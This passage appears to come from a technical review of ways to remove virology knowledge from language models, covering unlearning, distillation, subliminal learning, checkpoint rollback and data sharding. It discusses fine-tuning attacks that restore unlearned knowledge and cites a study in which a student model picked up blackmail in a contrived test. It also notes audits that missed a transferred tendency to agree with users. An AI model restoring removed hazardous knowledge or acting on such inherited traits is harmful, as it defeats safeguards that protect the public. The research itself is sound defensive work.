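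Undertraining fits these figures well. The small models had the same kind of damage and recovered once they had enough text. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model trained from random weights on only a retain set scored nearly zero on every evaluation because it never learned basic language. But the Gemma results may have other causes. The team had no access to Google's corpus, and their substitute may have lacked some of what MMLU tests, in which case more of the same text would help only up to a point. Repairing the same model for longer would distinguish between these explanations.

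It's also hard to say how much text would be enough. At an α of 0.6, the language model needed about 35 per cent of its pretraining corpus, or 700 million tokens. Gemma would need 700 billion tokens if the requirement scales with corpus size, or about 14 billion if it scales with parameter count. Even the lower figure is nearly 50 times what Lee and colleagues used. The arithmetic model recovered with about 20 million tokens, but its test covered only addition and subtraction, and a general-purpose model has far more to recover.

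With the β chosen for Gemma, every weight shrinks by a quarter, which destroys no information because dividing the weights by 0.75 would restore them. The models must therefore have become more resistant during the repair, when the weights moved to new values. Because this repair was very short, the improvement may also be weak evidence of how a heavily damaged and fully repaired model of that size would behave.

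### Evidence from larger models

The main result comes from models of 100 and 300 million parameters because only the original developer of a large model could run the full experiment on it. To measure how close a student comes to an oracle, researchers have to pretrain both the ordinary model and the oracle, then distil a new student for every unlearning method. Even at this size, pretraining the language models took two to three days on four high-end processors. For a downloaded model such as Gemma, the researchers could neither build an oracle nor distil on the original corpus.

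These small models are also unlike the ones a developer would want to protect. The language model had a loss of 4.94 on English, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 0.7 per cent and had little general ability to lose. Half of its corpus was target text, and Korean is much easier to tell apart from English than dual-use virology is from ordinary biology. Arithmetic was a harder test of this separation, and Unlearn-and-Distill had its weakest result there.

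No larger test of Unlearn-and-Distill appears to have been published by December 2026. *Can Native Safety Travel* (2026) reports a related experiment, which distils a model from O'Brien and colleagues' filtering work into Zephyr-7B, a model that already knew the biology. This resembles oracle matching at 7 billion parameters. The paper tests whether the forgetting lasts by fine-tuning the student on school mathematics, a much gentler test than fine-tuning on biology. Because Zephyr starts from its own weights, the oracle-matching result suggests that fine-tuning on biology papers would quickly restore the knowledge.

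The same caution applies to other methods that use distillation but start from the original weights. In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) steer a large model with two small ones, only one of which has seen the forget set, and then train the large model to reproduce the steered predictions. Under repeated prompting, the trained model revealed no more than a retrained model did. Zhong and colleagues tested their distilled model with a prompt that told it to ignore earlier instructions. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so neither test shows whether the removal would survive fine-tuning. The matched models of Lee and colleagues also looked like the oracle until they were fine-tuned.

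One method that starts from the original weights does seem to resist fine-tuning. In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, Luong and Chen (2026) copy a fine-tuned model, shrink the copy's weights halfway back towards their values before fine-tuning, and briefly retrain the copy on the retain set. They measure how its predictions change, double those changes in most rounds to estimate what an oracle would predict, and train the model itself on the estimate. In a test with invented authors on a one-billion-parameter model, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on half of the forgotten authors and asked it about the other half. By their measures, it stayed within 0.008 of an oracle put through the same attack, 2.4 times closer than any other method they compared.

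This doesn't necessarily contradict the oracle-matching result, because the two attacks measure different things. Luong and Chen tested whether facts outside the attack data come back, while Lee and colleagues measured how fast a model relearns the domain it is training on. The model had also learned about the invented authors in a short fine-tuning stage, so that knowledge was probably less entrenched than knowledge from a billion tokens of pretraining. Luong and Chen acknowledge that their method needs the weights from before the model learned the material and doesn't apply to knowledge from pretraining, so it would not help with virology that a model picked up from the web.

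Other work from 2026 reports more lasting removal on WMDP without any distillation, which would count against Lee's pessimism if it held up:

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) works on the minor components of a model's internal representations. Adding this to RMU lowered accuracy after an attack in both biology and cybersecurity, with MMLU scores about the same or better.
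- *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a further training stage after RMU. On a model with 3 billion parameters, this reduced how much of the target came back after either harmful or harmless fine-tuning.
- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) changes the unlearning objective so that later fine-tuning makes slower progress. After fine-tuning on 60 samples, Zephyr-7B got 36 per cent of the biology questions right, compared with 63 per cent for the same method without the change.

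Sixty samples is a very small attack. Even at 2,048 tokens each, they would total about 120,000 tokens, while Lee and colleagues used 8 million on a model one-seventieth the size. The kind of attack also matters. RepNoise became much easier to undo when Lee and colleagues shrank the weights of their Gemma models by 5 per cent before fine-tuning, although it had held up better against their other attacks.

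## Does hidden knowledge pass from teacher to student?

Distilling an unlearned model helps only if the student doesn't learn the virology that remains in the teacher's weights. The student trains on the teacher's outputs, not its weights, but those outputs could still carry virology in several ways. The teacher may still predict some virology text well because the unlearning missed it. Its probabilities for less likely words may contain facts that its top answer doesn't show. Its outputs on unrelated material, such as lists of numbers, may also pass something on, an effect known as subliminal learning.

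### Text that the unlearning missed

The forget set used to unlearn virology is small, but distillation uses the whole pretraining corpus. The teacher might produce noise on WMDP papers but still predict the text of a forum post about the same viruses, and the student would learn from those predictions much as it would from the post itself. The critic who compared Unlearn-and-Distill to filtering was worried about this when objecting that current unlearning is shallow.

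The UNDO team replied that filtering the text can also let hidden knowledge through. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns, and the model should not learn where one of them is. A filter deletes every sentence about that town but keeps a harmless sentence about the other. If the teacher is an ordinary model, it gives both towns a high probability at the end of the harmless sentence, so the student learns both. In the team's preliminary experiment, filtering the text and then distilling was ineffective on a set of simple stories, though it worked better on English and Korean.

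The example shows the danger of distilling from an ordinary teacher. An unlearned teacher is safer only if unlearning also changed its predictions on harmless sentences, and the critic suspected, with about 60 per cent confidence, that RMU leaves those predictions almost unchanged. The team thought that small differences in them mattered but had not measured them. RMU's result after distillation was weak in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, which fits the critic's objection. Unlearning could also miss more virology than Korean, because virology appears in many kinds of writing while Korean is so easy to recognise that unlearning probably misses little of it. Before distilling, a developer could at least measure the teacher's loss on virology text from sources outside the forget set.

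### Facts in the teacher's probabilities

A student trained on text generated by the teacher learns from one token at each position, called a hard label. Unlearn-and-Distill uses soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Soft labels contain far more information, some of which may concern facts that are not in the text.

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested this with facts that nobody could work out. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 teacher to memorise 6,000 strings of three random numbers, each paired at random with one of 1,000 labels. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of the strings and tested the students on the rest. A student trained on 20 per cent of the strings got 21 per cent of the unseen ones right, and a student trained on 80 per cent got 65 per cent right, compared with 0.1 per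 cent for guessing.

A simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher has *d* weights **w** and gives each input **x** the score

$$z=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

Each soft label reveals *z*, which gives the student one equation for the *d* unknown weights. If the teacher memorised *n* items and the student is trained on a fraction ρ of them, the student can solve for all the weights once ρ*n* reaches *d*, provided the equations are independent. It then has everything the teacher memorised, including the items it was not trained on. A hard label reveals only the sign of *z*, which is much less informative.

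How much leaks depends on the temperature τ, which sets how strongly the teacher's scores favour the top answer:

$$p_\tau(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

A high temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities and makes the differences among unlikely answers easier to learn from. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small transformer to memorise 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic, stopping before it learned the general rule. At a temperature of 10, students that saw enough of these sums got all the remaining memorised ones right, but did badly on sums the teacher had not memorised. At 0.1, the labels put nearly all the probability on one answer, and the students' results no longer depended on the teacher.

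These teachers still displayed what they had memorised, whereas an unlearned teacher gives uninformative answers about virology. Any leak would therefore have to come through its predictions on other text, which remain close to the original model's. In the linear example, knowledge also cannot be suppressed, because the outputs completely determine the weights. In a language model, very different weights can produce the same outputs, as the oracle-matching experiment showed. Soft labels can probably leak virology knowledge that still affects some of the teacher's outputs, but not knowledge that affects none of them, though nobody has tested this directly.

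Memorised passages pass less readily between language models. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages, then used the same passages to distil it into a student with 1.4 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if a model could continue its first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinary fine-tuned model of the student's size had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them, or 0.9 per cent. The student had trained on every passage, so the experiment didn't test whether distillation passes on facts the student has never seen.

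The result is less reassuring for a whole domain, because a model can understand virology without reciting any paper. In the same study, distillation gave a student from the OLMo-2 family most of its teacher's advantage in prediction but very little of its verbatim memory. The student's loss on new text was 3.44, compared with 3.41 for the teacher and 3.67 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. The student had memorised 0.09 per cent of the passages, compared with 8.9 per cent for the teacher.

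Hard labels are not necessarily safer than soft ones. Borkar and colleagues found that, compared with students trained on the teacher's probabilities, students trained on text the teacher wrote inherited 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. They also found that a higher temperature reduced memorisation, whereas Behrens and Zdeborová found that it increased leakage. Reciting a passage requires the top prediction to be right 50 times in a row, so flattening the probabilities may make recitation harder while revealing more about everything else.

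### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in July 2025. In their best-known experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the researchers give the teacher a prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. A student fine-tuned on these lists, without the prompt, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though the lists never mention cats.

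Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network has a few spare outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to recognise digits also changes its spare outputs, because they depend on the same inner layers. The student then learns to match only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. Afterwards it recognises digits well above chance, although it has never trained on a digit or a label. Li, Ying and colleagues (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026) found in controlled experiments that this works only if the student starts with the same random weights as the teacher.

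Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why the starting weights matter. In the version given by Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, the teacher and student both start at weights θ₀, and a little training moves the teacher by Δ. Let *J*(*x*) be the matrix of how fast each output on input *x* changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*(*x*)Δ. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by

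$$\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\|J(x)\Delta\|^2\right]\ge 0$$

where η is the learning rate. Since an average of squares can't be negative, the student moves partly towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to it. This holds for any input, including noise. If Δ was itself a small step that improved the teacher's digit recognition, the student's step will improve its own or leave it unchanged. With different starting weights, the two models' outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to digits, and the argument fails.

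The theorem covers only a small step near the shared starting point, so it guarantees nothing about a full training run, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. Kitkana and Arora therefore followed the digit experiment step by step with 100 sets of random weights (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026). The students' updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78 per cent of steps, and average accuracy reached 55 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the students matched the spare outputs just as well.

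### Later replications and exceptions

In most experiments, the teacher passes on a preference, which is much simpler than knowledge of a field. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested skills instead in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to reproduce the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that no model could have met in pretraining. A student then trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, with all digits and task-related words removed. The student accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula fitted to the task. It did so only when trained on soft labels. With hard labels, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the numbers.

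Dubiński and colleagues also raised a model's accuracy at counting letters from 27 to 60 per cent by training it on unrelated text, this time with hard labels. But when a student from a different model family trained on text from a letter-counting teacher, it scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a control. The student was able to learn the task, since training it directly on letter counting raised its score to 81 per cent.

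Later work shows that a shared start is not strictly necessary for preferences. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed on a liking for particular animals through number lists, using models with 160 million parameters. They counted the runs in which the student liked the animal more than every control student did:

| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
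|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same weights, but it can occur when they don't. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar difference between model families. After training on a million lists of numbers generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, while a Llama model did so in a few per cent.

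Tang and colleagues found that with soft labels, students that came from the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. Much of the transfer probably wasn't subliminal, since soft labels include probabilities for the animal's name even when the text never mentions it. When they removed animal names from the training loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter teacher to the 410-million-parameter student.

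Removing the obvious words may not be enough, however. Madl removed the name of a company or similar entity from the loss and found that the student's probability for it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its previous level. Words with similar output weights passed on the preference, even when the teacher and student had different starting weights. A developer who removed virus names from the soft labels could face the same problem, although a preference for one name is far simpler than knowledge of what a virus does.

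The effect may also depend on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of training low-rank adapters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect while updating all the weights of a small model, so we can't assume that a student distilled from scratch is at little risk just because its training updates every weight.

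### What this implies for an unlearned teacher

The theorem gives no reason to expect subliminal learning in a student with new random weights. Developers should use a new random seed, because reusing the original model's seed could give the student the same starting point as its teacher. The theorem would not guarantee subliminal learning in that case, since the teacher would have moved far from that point, but it could still happen, as it did when the digit students trained over many steps. This risk is an inference, as no published experiment appears to have compared old and new seeds for an unlearned teacher.

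A student's receptiveness can also change during training. Tang and colleagues found that, when trained on soft labels, a student taken from step 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing from later teachers, while students from step 4,000 onwards did acquire the preference. A fresh student might therefore be unreceptive at first but become receptive early in a long distillation run.

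UNDO carries a more obvious risk, because its student is a partly damaged copy of the teacher. The difference between their weights is

$$\theta_T-\theta_S=\alpha\,(\theta_T-\beta N)$$

where θ with the subscript *T* is the unlearned teacher, θ with the subscript *S* is the damaged student, and α, β and *N* are the damage settings and the noise, as before. If α is small enough for the theorem's approximation to hold, putting this difference in place of Δ implies that the first distillation step moves the student back towards the teacher's weights, which still contain suppressed virology. Repairing the student could thus restore some of what the damage removed, even if the teacher's outputs showed no virology.

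Nobody appears to have tested this either. Lee and colleagues found that less damaged copies were less resistant to fine-tuning, as the argument predicts, but those copies also start with more of the old weights, which could also explain the result. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share the internal structures that turn a trait into changes in the output. If so, heavy damage to the student might weaken the transfer.

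These experiments also differ from unlearning because the teachers that passed on a preference for cats or a skill at counting letters displayed it when prompted, whereas an unlearned teacher's virology is suppressed. The most direct evidence on suppressed abilities comes from Lee and colleagues' fresh students. Some of them relearned Korean or arithmetic almost as slowly as the oracle, so little of the ability can have passed to them by any route. No study appears to have passed a body of facts through unrelated text. The closest result is the random-network skill, which passed only in part.

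### Traits that survive filtering

Behaviour can pass from teacher to student even when developers remove the examples that seem responsible. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) examined this in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example responses. The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses from different teachers. When the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. It did not show these traits when trained on the prompts' original responses, which other companies' models had written.

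Only 734 of the prompts had responses that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with the other models' responses removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing Gemini's responses to 540 role-play prompts removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did little. Gemini's remaining responses were evidently enough to pass on both traits unless something else taught the student to behave differently.

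Google DeepMind took this as evidence against subliminal learning, since the two Gemini models had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues' later results weaken that argument, but there is a simpler explanation than subliminal learning. The responses were ordinary text, and the filters may have missed mild forms of the same habits in some of them.

A habit such as role-playing can show up in almost any response, but a student can learn a fact about a virus only if that fact affects the teacher's output somewhere. The finding is therefore only indirect evidence about virology knowledge. It still suggests that developers should change the teacher rather than just filter its output, which favours unlearning before distillation.

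### How to test for leakage

The basic test is to fine-tune the student and an oracle on the target domain and compare how quickly they learn it. A student that seems to lack knowledge of the domain but learns it faster than the oracle has probably inherited some from its teacher. Distillation itself may affect how fast a model learns, so a better control is a second student distilled from the oracle on the same text for the same number of steps. Lee and colleagues trained such students in their oracle-matching experiment.

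If the student does learn too fast, further experiments can locate the leak:

- **Starting weights.** Distil one student from new random weights and another from those the original model started with. Faster relearning in the second would point to subliminal learning. For UNDO, distil equally damaged copies from the unlearned teacher and from the oracle, so that both start with the same leftover knowledge.
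- **Distillation text.** Distil a student without any virology text. If the leak stops, the teacher was probably still predicting some of that text well. If it continues, harmless text is carrying the information.
- **Output format.** Compare full probabilities, only the most likely tokens, and text written by the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová found that deleting the smallest probabilities reduced leakage, but Tang and colleagues found that using only the top few tokens could increase the transfer of a preference.

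To test whether facts pass to the student, a developer could add invented facts to the virology text before pretraining a small model, then unlearn virology from the model and distil it into a student. Fine-tuning the student on half of the invented facts and testing it on the other half would show whether any had leaked, because they can't be worked out from general biology. A control student that never had access to them would show how many can be guessed.

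These tests require training several models, so a check that worked before distillation would save a lot of computation. In digit networks, Madl could predict how much would pass to a student from the angle between the student's first update and the direction in which the teacher had moved. The rank correlation was about 0.95. But the method was unreliable for language models. A tendency to agree with the user passed to students at about 63 per cent of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

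## Can a developer return to an earlier checkpoint instead of starting again?

A student distilled from random weights has to relearn everything, including the grammar and general science that nobody wanted to remove. The developer may have a better starting point in a copy of the model saved before the virology came in. Rollback means finding the last such checkpoint, filtering the data that followed it, and training on from there. If the whole run used *T* tokens and the checkpoint comes after the first *c* of them, the share of the run to repeat is

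$$\frac{T-c}{T}$$

plus any later fine-tuning. If the checkpoint is clean, the new model has never trained on virology, apart from what the filter misses. It should therefore resist fine-tuning about as well as a model filtered from the start.

Rollback takes the least compute when the data to be removed arrived late in training, which is also when ordinary unlearning can be slowest. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* fine-tunes models on four datasets in different orders, then uses gradient ascent to unlearn one of them, a set of safety refusals. In all five models tested, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 2.9 in that case, compared with 7.2 to 14.9 for the other orders.

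### A run of 550 billion tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. If all the virology in such a run came from papers added in mid-training, a developer could remove it by returning to the end of pretraining and repeating 50 of the 550 billion tokens, or about 9 per cent of the run. If the papers came only in the last 10 billion tokens, the developer could return to a checkpoint from just before them and repeat less than 2 per cent.

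A suitable checkpoint is likely to exist. EleutherAI's model card for *deep ignorance unfiltered* lists 101 checkpoints from pretraining and 11 from mid-training. If they are evenly spaced, there is one every 5 billion tokens, so starting from the nearest clean one would add less than 1 per cent to the cost.

Rollback saves much less training when the virology is spread through the corpus. If the documents flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search are of average length, they contain about 42 billion tokens in the first stage and 4.7 billion in the second. Redoing the second stage would still mean repeating only 9 per cent of the run, but the model would already have trained on 90 per cent of the flagged text. Going back to the middle of pretraining would mean repeating 55 per cent of the run and would remove only about 55 per cent of the flagged text.

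Their narrowest filter gives a similar result. It removed 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents and 2.02 per cent of mid-training documents, so hazardous text was about twice as common in mid-training. But because pretraining was ten times as long, it still supplied more than four-fifths of the hazardous text.

### Filtering one stage or both

The obvious test of rollback would be a model with unfiltered pretraining and filtered mid-training. None of the finished models that O'Brien and colleagues released had filtering in only one stage. The closest are models with a different filter in each stage. The table gives the average score on the two harder versions of WMDP's biology test, where guessing would get about 25 per cent, and on the four general tests:

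| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Biology (per cent) | General (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 29.9 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 30.4 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 30.5 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 31.0 | 56.2 |

The four filtered models score within about a point of one another on biology, so it made little difference which stage had the stricter filter. But all four had some filtering from the start, so we can't use them to judge how well a filter works if it begins only at mid-training.

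The unfiltered checkpoint from the end of pretraining is more informative. A table of results posted by Kyle1668 and nielsr for the model card lists its biology average as 37.16 per cent, so mid-training added 2.5 points. Filtering both stages lowered the finished model's score by 9 to 10 points. Even if new mid-training taught the model no biology, returning to this checkpoint would achieve only about a quarter of that reduction. Some of the 2.5 points may also come from practice with exam questions, which raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models in a separate experiment.

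Somebody could check this estimate directly by repeating mid-training, since the checkpoint, training data and filtering code are all public. That would take about 1,400 processor-hours, based on the 15,600 for the whole run.

Other evidence favours starting early. Rathi and Radford report that most of the gains from filtering come early in training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models received safety data starting at different points in pretraining. In one setting, the models that received it from the beginning were the safest after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. That result concerns behaviour rather than knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about virology.

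A developer who has not yet begun training could make rollback cheap by holding back all virology data until mid-training. The checkpoint at the end of pretraining would then contain no virology, and the developer could finish training from it twice, once with virology and once without, for about 109 per cent of the cost of a single run. This requires filtering the whole pretraining corpus first, so it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

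### Restarting an old run

A developer needs more than a checkpoint's weights to resume training smoothly. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, usually changes during a run according to a schedule. Restarting with too high a rate can damage what the model already knows, while too low a rate leaves it unable to learn much from the remaining data. O'Brien and colleagues reset the learning rate between stages, so that boundary is a convenient place to restart. A developer who restarts mid-stage has to restore the old schedule or design a new one.

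The optimizer's running averages of past updates also affect training, so two copies of a model with identical weights but different averages will develop differently on the same data. A developer who saved only the weights can restart the averages from zero and raise the learning rate gradually, but the restarted run will not match the original exactly.

It may also be hard to tell which checkpoint is clean if nobody recorded the order of the data. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers keep an index of when a model encounters each piece of information. Without one, a developer could measure the loss on virology text at each checkpoint. A sudden drop would suggest that the model had just trained on a batch of virology papers. If the loss fell steadily from the start, that would suggest no useful checkpoint is clean.

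The developer must then repeat everything that followed the checkpoint, and fine-tuning can be complicated. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from two others that started from the same pretrained checkpoint. One went through large-scale reinforcement learning, and the other had separate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety. The developers then distilled both into a single model. Replacing the pretrained checkpoint would mean repeating both lines of training and the distillation. Reusing the old models as teachers would save work, but they would still contain the virology knowledge and could pass it on to the new model.

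### Sharding the data

A developer can reduce retraining by limiting how much of the model each document can affect. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) do this in *Machine Unlearning* with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), an exact unlearning method that trains a separate sub-model on each of *S* shards of the training data. The sub-models exchange no updates during training, and they vote on each answer.

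Slicing adds a form of rollback within each shard. The developer divides the shard into *R* slices, trains on the first, then on the first two, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each new slice. After a deletion, training restarts from the last checkpoint that had not seen the record. The later rounds cover more data and are the most expensive, and a deletion always requires repeating them. The expected share of the sub-model's training to repeat is

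$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3R}$$

so slicing alone can never make a random deletion more than 1.5 times as fast on average.

Sharding saves much more, but only for a few deletions. If *K* records scattered at random through a dataset of *N* have to go at once, the expected number of records to retrain on is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K$$

The term (1 − 1/*S*)<sup>*K*</sup> is the chance that a given shard contains none of the deleted records. With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 5 per cent of the data, 10 deletions mean about 40 per cent, and 60 mean about 95 per cent. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappear once the number of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards.

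SISA was meant for privacy requests, which its designers say affect around one record in a million. Even O'Brien and colleagues' narrowest filter removed about 9,400 documents in every million. Virology documents that common would appear in every shard, so the developer would have to retrain every sub-model. Adding shards wouldn't solve the problem, because having one shard for every three deletions would leave only about 300 documents in each, far too few to train a language model.

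Sharding can also make the model less accurate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining after 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast after 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 image categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast after 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each sub-model had too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy in a similar test, but that starting model would also have to be free of virology.

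Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records that are most likely to be deleted. A developer could put all the virology data in one shard and later discard the sub-model trained on it. But the developer would have to classify the whole corpus before training, which is most of the work of filtering it.

### Replaying a run exactly

Retraining can also aim to reproduce the original run exactly, except for the deleted records. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how to do this for language models if the developer prepares for it before training.

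The developer must keep a checkpoint saved before the model saw the first deleted text, including the optimizer's averages, and a list of the texts in training order. A log also records the random seed, learning rate and update number for each small batch. The replay must use the same software and the same type of processor, since small differences in rounding can change the result.

During the replay, a dummy text replaces each deleted one and has zero weight in the training loss. Every other text keeps its original place in the sequence. The loss has to be summed over the texts in a batch rather than averaged, because deleting a text from an average would change the weight of the others. When Abdullah X instead removed the texts and closed the gaps, the resulting model was different in all four tests, although the remaining data were the same.

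The largest test used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and deleted a random 5 per cent of its 20,256 training texts. The replayed model matched a separate run of the same procedure in every weight and in the state of the optimizer, but the two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison could miss an error common to both. Checkpoints take up nearly all the storage, since one was 11.1 gigabytes and the log and list of texts together were 4.1 megabytes.

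Exact replay does little to reduce the cost. If *m* deleted texts are scattered at random through a single pass over *T* texts, the first of them comes on average at position (*T* + 1)/(*m* + 1). Even with a checkpoint just before it, the expected share of the run to replay is

$$\frac{(T+1)\,m}{T\,(m+1)}\approx\frac{m}{m+1}$$

Deleting one text means replaying half the run on average, deleting 20 means replaying 95 per cent, and deleting 1,013 means replaying 99.9 per cent. In the test on the larger model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. In a smaller model, deleting texts from late in the run meant repeating only 41 per cent of the updates. The same calculation applies to ordinary rollback, because virology texts scattered through a web corpus will almost certainly appear near the start of the run.

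All these tests ran on a single processor and continued the training of existing models. Nobody has shown that the method works for the original pretraining of a large model, where many processors combine their results. Exactness is also less useful for removing a domain than for honouring a legal request to delete a record, because the model would still learn any virology missing from the deletion list during the replay.

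### Subtracting the effect of the data

Model State Arithmetic, the method that Rezaei and colleagues propose, uses an old checkpoint without repeating the training that followed it. The developer fine-tunes the checkpoint on the forget set and records how its weights change. Subtracting that change from the finished model should undo some of what the same data did to it. If θ₀ stands for the checkpoint's weights, θ₁ for its weights after training on the forget set, and θ with the subscript *D* for the finished model, then

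$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}}=\theta_D-\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)+\beta\,(\theta_2-\theta_0)$$

The optional last term adds back the effect of some retained data, where θ₂ is the weights after training on a sample of that data. α and β set the size of each correction, and the developer chooses them by testing several values. The computation required depends on the size of the forget set rather than the rest of the corpus, and the later fine-tuning stays in place.

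The method is approximate because a text's effect on a model depends on what the model already knows. A virology paper changes the weights of a half-trained model differently from those of a finished one, and later training builds on the change. An older method, amnesiac unlearning, records the actual updates from batches that contained the deleted data and subtracts those instead. Rezaei and colleagues point out that this means storing one number per model weight for every such update. With virology in a large share of batches, the storage would be enormous.

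They tested their method on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using a model from the OLMo-2 family with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on all the authors and then tried to remove a tenth of them. A language model judged whether each answer was closest to the truth, to a false answer, or to the answer of an ideal model that had never seen the forgotten authors. The results, in per cent, were:

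| Model | Forgot the true answer | Matched the ideal model | Kept the other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19 | 14 | 94 |
| Model State Arithmetic, latest clean checkpoint | 84 | 42 | 82 |
| Model State Arithmetic, much older checkpoint | 78 | 31 | 64 |
| RMU | 92 | 8 | 94 |
| Ideal model | 99 | 99 | 100 |

RMU removed more of the target knowledge and preserved more of the other knowledge, but the resulting model's answers rarely matched the ideal model's because it often refused to respond. This is a drawback when the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the data. A developer who only wants to suppress virology might reasonably prefer RMU.

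The method did best at repairing damage from false information. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on false statements about well-known subjects had lowered its accuracy on questions about those subjects from 64.8 to 44.3 per cent. Subtracting the effect of the statements raised accuracy to 64.0 per cent, while the best of the other methods reached 49.2 per cent.

The checkpoint can be quite old. The older one in the table had been trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion for the model before it learned about the invented authors. Using the older checkpoint undid the false information almost as well as using the latest one, but in the test with invented authors it destroyed far more of what the model should have kept.

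A clean checkpoint, from before the model first saw the unwanted material, is more useful than a recent one. Rezaei and colleagues trained a smaller model on the invented authors, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, then on the authors again. With checkpoints from before the first exposure, the unlearned model forgot 75 to 76 per cent of the answers, compared with 67 per cent for later checkpoints. For virology picked up throughout pretraining, the only clean checkpoints might come from the first moments of training, when the model has learned very little language. Changes to such a model would probably be a poor guide to how virology affected the finished one.

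Rezaei and colleagues did not test whether adversarial fine-tuning brings the removed material back. In Kodama and colleagues' small networks, a similar subtraction, calculated from the finished model rather than an old checkpoint, was almost as easy to undo as gradient ascent. An older checkpoint may give a better estimate of what to subtract, but the resulting model still starts from weights trained on the virology. Rolling back to a clean checkpoint avoids that problem, but the developer then has to repeat the training that followed it.

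## Can a model be trained so that a domain can be taken out later?

Rollback repeats so much training because virology text changes weights throughout the network, often from the start of the run. A developer can avoid this by choosing before pretraining which weights the virology text may change. The model still trains on virology, but most of what it learns from that text ends up in a known part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

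### Gradient routing

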